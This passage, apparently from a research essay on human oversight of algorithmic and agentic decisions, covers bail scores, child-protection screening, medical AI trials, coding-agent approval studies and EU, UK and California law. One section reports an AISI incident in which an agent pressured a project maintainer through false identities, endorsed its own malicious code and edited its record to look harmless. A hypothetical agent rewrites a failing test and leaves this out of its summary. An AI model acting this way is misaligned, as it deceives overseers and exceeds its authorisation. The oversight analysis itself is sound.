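The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would be arrested again if they received a signature bond, and about the same number who would stay out of trouble. With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to ten fewer people who were then arrested again. With or without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 600 people who stayed out of trouble, so the number who paid cash bail unnecessarily did not change. The score therefore prevented ten errors, although nobody can say how many of the 260 people with cash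 bail would have been arrested again.

When Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison with the real data, they found no significant change in the error rate. They also estimated that the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the human did if it had made every decision alone. Llama 3, an open-source language model that they gave the same information, was also harsher than the human.

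This appears to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it. The studies covered different courts and tools, which may be enough to explain the difference. The threshold for recommending cash bail also matters. A county formula makes the recommendation by combining the PSA's three risk scores with other information, including how much risk the county will tolerate. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the court imposed it in about 25%. A tool with a strict threshold will recommend unnecessary bail more often, even if it ranks people by risk reasonably well. The county could have changed the formula without changing the model that produces the risk scores.

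The choice between human and PSA also depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the human was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The analysis uses interim data from around 40% of the trial's cases and is meant to illustrate the method, not to give the final result. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high risk scores. The later paper found no significant effect on error rates for either sex.

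A county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the Dane County court would receive the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The county made this decision before it had the results, and its justice council heard the final report four years later. According to the council's *2024 Year in Review*, the officials at these hearings may use the scores but do not have to follow the recommendations.

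### The power of a recommendation

A small average effect can hide a larger one in close cases. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing for a man accused of punching a woman and taking her phone when she called the police. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and said he would go along with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), so the man got a signature bond.

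In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases.

Albright thinks recommendations change how much blame a judge risks for a decision, as well as what she believes. If she releases a defendant against a recommendation and he commits a crime, she may face blame. If the recommendation was to release him, she can point to it. The risk score is the same in both cases, so whoever writes the rule that turns scores into recommendations gains influence over her without improving the prediction.

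Judges also followed the recommendations unevenly. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail. An agency that tested only the scores for bias would have missed this.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the studies do not show judges relying on them too much. The average effects support the first conclusion. The second is less certain, because judges often override the scores, but that doesn't show they do so in the right cases. In the courts studied so far, judges still have most of the influence over the decision. Any influence they have lost has gone to the people who set a cut-off or write a recommendation, who gain most when the judge is undecided.

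### Child-protection screeners who saw the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer fault created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide whether an allegation of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of items in government records into a score from 1 to 20. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the records, so staff saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high.

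In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

The tool changed which families the county investigated but not how many. Screeners sent about 45% of calls for investigation before and after the county adopted it, probably because staffing limits the number of investigations. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the software marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Among calls whose correct score was above this threshold, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

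Screeners and supervisors sent for investigation only 66% of the calls marked "mandatory", and 57% of the calls marked that way only because of the fault. Screeners did better at noticing when the tool's score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest.

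More than half of the investigations into these underrated calls led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of investigations into other calls in the same range. This suggests that the screeners had noticed something real. But selective labels are a problem here too, since nobody investigated the calls that screeners closed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. A screener hired later might have less practice reading the records and trust the score more. The study can't test this, and its data are now almost nine years old.

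The result is encouraging but limited, partly because most of the errors were small. Screeners also corrected scores that were too high much less consistently than scores that were too low, so their judgement protected families from overestimates less than it protected children from underestimates. More than half of the calls wrongly marked "mandatory" still led to an investigation, though the call itself may have justified some of these.

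The supervisor rule took some of the decision away from the screener. She could previously close a call with a score of 18 on her own authority, but now she had to persuade a supervisor first. The cutoff at 18 therefore had more influence over which families got a visit.

### Clerks who almost never objected

Staff in Poland's unemployment offices had less reason to object. In 2014 the government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked set questions, and the computer used the answers to assign a profile, which determined what kinds of help the person could receive. People with the third profile were often eligible for very little help.

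Clerks were allowed to change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Clerks had little time for each person, and some feared that their supervisors would question a change.

Like any agreement rate, this one doesn't measure how often the clerks were right to agree. It also counts only formal changes, so it would leave out cases where a clerk steered someone towards answers that produced a better profile. But three categories and a fixed list of questions are unlikely to have suited 169 out of 170 people so well that a clerk who met them had nothing to correct. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis.

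The Polish clerks and the Allegheny screeners both had the power to disagree. But the screeners had a separate source of information in the call and the records, and they were used to deciding without a score. The Polish clerks relied mainly on the same interview that the computer had scored.

### From the desk to the design office

Political scientists were studying this kind of change well before governments used machine learning. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because rules never settle every case and the people who apply them have to use their discretion. A welfare worker does this when she believes a claimant's excuse for a missed appointment.

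Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers changed officials' discretion in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In one of their examples, Dutch student grants, officials had once considered applications individually. Later they typed details into a form, and the software guided them to the answer. Eventually the system handled most cases with no official involved. Bovens and Zouridis argued that the discretion had passed to the people who designed the system and translated the law into its categories.

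The Allegheny tool, for example, calculates two risks for every child in a referral and displays the highest number. A family with four children therefore has more chances of a high score than a family with one. There is a reasonable case for this, since one child in serious danger is enough to justify a visit. But a designer made that choice for every large family in the county, and a screener who sees a score of 17 may not know that it depends on a single child.

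These designers, like whoever set the hospital's threshold for nurses' calls, make a policy and don't judge individual cases. When a Polish clerk accepted a profile without thinking about it, possibly nobody had considered whether it suited the person. A fixed rule can have advantages, because it treats two people with the same answers alike and gives a clerk who dislikes one of them less room to treat that person worse.

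A default is a weaker form of the same influence. Allegheny's "mandatory" label left the screener free to close a call but made closing it more work than investigating. Bail recommendations also leave the judge free to decide, but they make one choice easier to defend. People who design defaults can shift many decisions without taking away anyone's authority, and the record will still show that a screener or a judge decided.

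### Breast screening with a published rule

The division of work can be much clearer in hospitals. In a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software determined how many radiologists read each woman's scan. Sweden's screening programme normally uses two. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored the risk of each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two.

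The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in the Lancet in January. The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have more interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment.

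| | AI-supported screening | Two readings without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates come from HealthDay (2026), and the other figures come from the medical reference service epocrates. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group.

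The 12% reduction in interval cancers could easily be chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, and it did, which is impressive given how much less work the radiologists did.

The same figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next appointment, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Some of the additional cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught. Others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up can help distinguish the two. AusDoc reports that the AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types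 and 21% fewer large ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

In this arrangement the second radiologist lost influence, because most scans no longer reached one, and the placing of the boundary between 9 and 10 came to matter more. A woman with a score of 9 depends on one radiologist's reading, and her score determines that before any radiologist has seen her scan. However, a radiologist still read every scan, and the programme published its rule along with the results, so another hospital can see exactly what the software determined and argue for a boundary at 8.

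### A stethoscope that doctors could leave in the drawer

TRICORDER, a British trial published in the Lancet in 2026, tested a stethoscope with three algorithms, for heart failure, irregular heart rhythm and valve disease. Doctors could choose whether to use it. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that researchers assigned 96 general practices with 701,933 patients to receive the stethoscopes and training, while 109 practices with 851,242 patients carried on as usual.

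After a year, the practices with AI stethoscopes had not diagnosed significantly more heart failure than those without them. Yet according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*, patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure.

Part of the explanation is that few patients were examined with the stethoscope. Digital Health reports 12,725, less than 2% of the patients registered at the 96 practices. That is two or three examinations a week in each practice. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) says many doctors did not use the device consistently. Suppose a practice normally diagnoses 100 cases of heart failure a year, five of them in patients examined with the stethoscope. If the device doubles those five to ten, the practice's total rises only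 from 100 to 105.

The doubling is also weaker evidence than the main result. The trial randomised practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine with the AI stethoscope. They may have used it when they already suspected heart failure, in which case these patients would have had more diagnoses anyway. Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* says the technology worked well. That may be true of the algorithms, but a health service pays for the effect on its patients, and the trial did not show a significant one.

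Here the doctor's decision whether to use the device largely determined the results, because the algorithms could influence a diagnosis only if she used it. In the Swedish programme, every scan in the AI group went through the software, so radiologists didn't have to remember to switch it on. The two cases involve different diseases and kinds of test, so comparing them can't show that automatically sending scans to the software explains the results on its own. But the comparison suggests that a trial of a model's accuracy will predict little about its effect if busy staff can skip the model.

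### Does skill survive?

Doctors who can overrule a model today may become less able to after several years of working with it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen.

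The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were already experienced when the software was introduced.

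The doctors may have come to rely on the highlights and searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational, so other changes between the two periods may also explain the decline. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. In that period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than the 28.4% found earlier without it. If the software helps at all, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions were different. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and it followed the doctors for too short a time to show whether the decline would last.

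The finding is therefore a reason to investigate loss of skill, but weak evidence of how large the loss is. A hospital could learn more by switching the software off on randomly chosen days, tracking each doctor's detection rate on those days over several years, and comparing the results with those of doctors at similar hospitals without the software. Managers in Allegheny County could run a similar test by hiding the score for a random sample of calls and checking whether screeners hired after 2016 read the records as well as those hired earlier.

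## Software agents that act and people who approve

The judges, screeners and radiologists in these studies received a model's output and acted on it themselves. An agent is a system, built on a language model, that uses software tools to act over many steps. A person decides whether to approve some of those steps and sees others only afterwards, if at all. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming.

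### One coding task, step by step

Suppose the bank's software wrongly records a missed payment when a due date falls on a public holiday and the borrower pays the next day. A developer opens a coding agent in the program's folder and asks it to fix the error.

The agent searches the folder and reads the files that look relevant. It usually does this without asking, because reading a file doesn't change it. It then proposes a plan to count a payment as on time if it arrives on the next working day, and she approves. The agent edits two files and asks permission to run the program's tests. One test fails, so the agent rewrites that test and runs all the tests again. It then writes a summary and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main program.

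| Step | What a person chooses | What the agent may settle unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Which fault to fix | What counts as fixed |
| Scope and permissions | Which folders the agent can change, which actions need approval | Which files to read |
| Plan | Whether to accept it | Anything the plan leaves out, such as which holidays count |
| Actions | Whether to allow those that trigger a request | How to write the code, what to do about a failed test |
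| Final review | Whether to merge the change | What the summary mentions |

The agent's choice of holiday calendar could decide whether someone gets a loan. If it uses a national calendar, a borrower whose region has an extra holiday may be wrongly marked as missing a payment. If one of our applicant's two missed payments came from this error, her score should have been 0.12 rather than 0.23. A bank with a threshold of 0.20 would then have refused her because of a choice that none of its staff knew about.

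Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how people and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than 100. A language model read the sessions, listed the "meaningful" decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. It may well have overlooked small choices, such as which holiday calendar to use, so the agent's true share could be higher.

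### How often people object

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. An earlier, undated Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off.

A careful user might also approve 97% of requests, since most are for routine commands. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

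An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a person to the check would have helped little. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was making the check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, although people who click quickly also get through more requests.

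Requests for permission are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a short script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything inside the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common kind of request, a single line containing the raw command, also gives the user the least information.

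Developers who read code carefully don't always read approval requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code may not reveal it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without a close look, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. The sample was not representative, and people may not describe their own habits accurately.

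Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to monitoring them. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A summary of the same study, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, says this share rose to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users were therefore still supervising the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

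### When code arrives faster than people can review it

A developer who approves every command without reading it may be relying on a colleague to check the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

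| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out slower damage.

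The same figures are weak evidence of how well people reviewed the code. A merge rate measures how often changes get through, so it would stay high even if reviewers approved changes without reading them. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The wrong holiday calendar could stay in the bank's software for years without anyone reverting the change.

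For every 100 pull requests the company had before the target, people reviewed 89. By April 2026 those 100 had become 310, of which people reviewed about 211. Only 1.5 times as many reviewers were handling more than twice as many reviews, and the number of pull requests that no colleague had reviewed had risen ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Reverts may have stayed flat because human reviewers had never caught many serious faults that tests and automated tools would miss. Or the code may now contain more undetected faults. The company could tell which explanation is right by having people thoroughly review a random sample of changes before merging them, and counting the faults that the usual process had missed.

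The volume of code may affect human review more than whether AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that AI-written pull requests typically got human review less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it.

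### The maintainer who said no

Reviewers also depend on what the author of a change shows them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. Its staff deliberately allowed them to use the internet and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

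In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used false identities to pressure one of them. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a second account posed as another person and endorsed the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of what is known about the incident comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American.

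A maintainer normally learns about a change from its description, the discussion around it and other people's opinions. Here the agent had written both the description and the endorsement, so what looked like two independent sources was one. The code was better evidence, because a false description doesn't change what the code does. The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County could similarly check a wrong score against the original records. A reviewer who approves a change after reading only its summary gives up that kind of check.

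An agent's summary can also mislead without any false identities. In its summary of the holiday fix, the agent might correctly report that all tests pass but leave out that it rewrote one of them.

The maintainer's refusal shows that human review can stop a deceptive agent, but one case can't show how often it will. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also cautions that the test conditions were unusual and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

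### A complete log that nobody reads

AISI had records of all 122 runs. After automated scans and expert analysis, its staff could list what the agents had done, but they could not establish when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The computation behind the recorded decisions remained opaque, and even an agent's reasoning text can be incomplete.

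A record also helps only once someone reads it. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July because its general security monitoring had flagged unusual data transfers.

Ordinary coding sessions also produce too much text to read closely. According to Anthropic, a typical session has about four rounds of instruction and work, and the agent writes an average of 2,400 words in each. That is roughly 9,600 words, or 40 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. A developer who ran five sessions a day would need more than three hours to read it all. Unlike the investigators of Robodebt, she might have a record of every important choice, but she would have to find those choices among thousands of words about trivial ones.

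Even a short log may not show who chose an action. Anthropic gives an example, adapted from its own incident records, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches from a shared server. The log would show her request and the command, but not whether she meant to include the shared server or only the copies on her own computer. Permission settings don't fully solve this problem. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked.

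*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a way to make agents' reports on long runs more reliable. By default, an agent that has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes must review its results, any tool failures and any important departures from the plan before it reports. A supervisor would have less to read, but because the agent reviews its own work, she would still need to check some of its reports against the log.

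### How much to approve at once

Since nobody can examine every action closely, some designers want people to approve a few large steps, such as a whole plan. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. A plan is also easier to judge. The bank's developer probably has a view on whether a payment on the next working day should count as on time, but may have no view on the fifteenth command they are asked to approve that afternoon.

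The gap between 39% and 3% probably exaggerates the difference in attention. A user may reject a plan only because she wants a small change, while most individual commands are harmless, so she has no reason to reject them.

Large steps also hide detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error in how the agent carries it out. The developer approved "the next working day" without knowing which calendar the agent would use. She also approved the plan before the test failed, so she never agreed to a rewritten test.

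Standing permission rules are another way of deciding in bulk, but an experiment with them had discouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

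The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

However, this group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still decided most actions one at a time. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people avoid committing in advance than that firm rules fail. Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after 50 requests, and this experiment involved far fewer, so approving each action may work well for short tasks but badly for long ones. Neither study compared people who approved a plan with people who approved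 every command in the same task, so the dispute remains open.

An agent could also work from an approved plan and stop before any action that can't be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action is notifying the person rather than giving her control. Developers seem to want similar safeguards. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

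This arrangement works only if the system recognises which actions are dangerous, and Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the planted commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live software. At the bank, the developer can easily reverse an edit to the holiday rule. But the agent should wait for her approval before overwriting every borrower's payment history, even if the overwrite takes only one command and she has already approved the plan.

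## Who counts as the decider in law, and what must be disclosed

If our applicant takes the bank to court over its refusal, the judge has to decide whether a legal rule on automated decisions covers it. Often that depends on how much a person contributed to the decision. The judge won't try to divide the decision among everyone who contributed, including the agent that may have picked the wrong holiday calendar, the managers who set the threshold at 0.20, and the loan officer who signed the letter.

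### One word in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if the person never objects.

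An organisation may still automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, she can put her case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a person's involvement in a decision counts only if it is more than a token gesture and she has the authority and competence to change the outcome. They rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let a bank escape the article by paying someone to press "confirm" on every refusal. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and an applicant can rarely prove that an officer had no influence. The best evidence would come from testing whether officers respond to the score or to the file, but only the bank can run that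 test.

### When the score is itself the decision

The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what it held. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not say which facts it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner for Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself fall under Article 22.

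The CJEU worked through three conditions:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court considered this broad enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so it met this condition.
3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, although SCHUFA itself had refused her nothing.

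The Court applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, not to the bank's refusal, so it didn't matter whether a bank employee had signed the refusal letter. An employee's involvement would matter only if it made the bank rely less on the score.

The Court was also concerned that two companies could avoid explaining a decision by splitting it between them. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the explanation that Article 22 decisions require. The bank might have owed her one, but could not have given it, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

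After the ruling, a credit agency whose clients draw strongly on its scores may produce them only under one of the exceptions in Article 22. Germany has a credit-scoring law that might authorise this, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because the law regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the score became a decision because of a factual finding about the bank. Suppose an agency sells scores to two lenders, and each lender receives 200 applicants with poor scores. One refuses 196 of them and the other refuses 120. For the first lender's applicants, the score very probably counts as a decision, which the agency has to justify and explain. It may not count as one for the second lender's applicants, although the agency did the same arithmetic. The Court set no percentage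 at which a score becomes a decision, and an agency may not know how closely its clients follow its scores.

Refusing 196 out of 200 also doesn't prove that the first lender's officers were following the score. The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's description without examining how the bank's staff worked. A lender that wanted to show its officers really decide could test them.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank like ours, which calculates its own scores. The broad meaning of "decision" would cover those scores, but the worry about splitting a decision between companies does not arise, because the bank has both the parameters and the power to lend. A court might therefore look at how the loan officer uses the score instead. If she nearly always follows it after a few seconds with the file, Article 22 probably applies either way.

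### Whether Article 22 is about to change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It wanted Article 22 to make clear that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. At present, an applicant can argue that a bank doesn't need to automate refusals because an employee could read the application, but the amendment would defeat that argument. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

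The change may not survive. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states no longer contained it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes that position on pseudonymised data, scientific research and deadlines for reporting breaches, but doesn't mention Article 22. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the governments have left the article alone. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree.

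### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

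The Act also lifted the general prohibition on automating significant decisions. An organisation may now automate most of them if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that a loan officer decides, because it can lawfully let the model decide. An applicant may get a more honest account of a refusal.

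California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test, under which a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as a substitute for a human decision, and the business must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions, such as hiring or housing, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules exclude much of the data banks hold about borrowers because a federal privacy law covers it.

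An inspector could check most of the requirements in California's test directly. She could ask an officer what a score of 0.23 means, look in the log to see whether he opened the file, and try to change a decision on his screen. The test is close to the conditions on power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It doesn't cover an officer who meets all three requirements but has a performance target that discourages him from disagreeing.

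### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone has complained about a decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

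These duties concern design and staffing and don't establish who decided a particular case. A bank could meet them on paper while its officers agreed with every score. In the opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has said exactly who the overseer should be or how anyone will enforce the requirement. Appointing a human overseer also doesn't guarantee that a human does the work. McClune mentions contractors who graded answers for OpenAI and lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

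Article 86 is more useful to our applicant. It covers significant decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a listed system's output, if the person affected believes they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of the decision and of the system's role in the decision procedure, which the model's parameters would not reveal. Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so if a loan officer did exercise judgement, the applicant could still rely on it even though she may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

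However, Article 86 probably won't help her, or anyone else, before December 2027. EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to a package of amendments called the Omnibus, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk list, and the rules that give the list its effect are among those postponed.

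### What the applicant must be told

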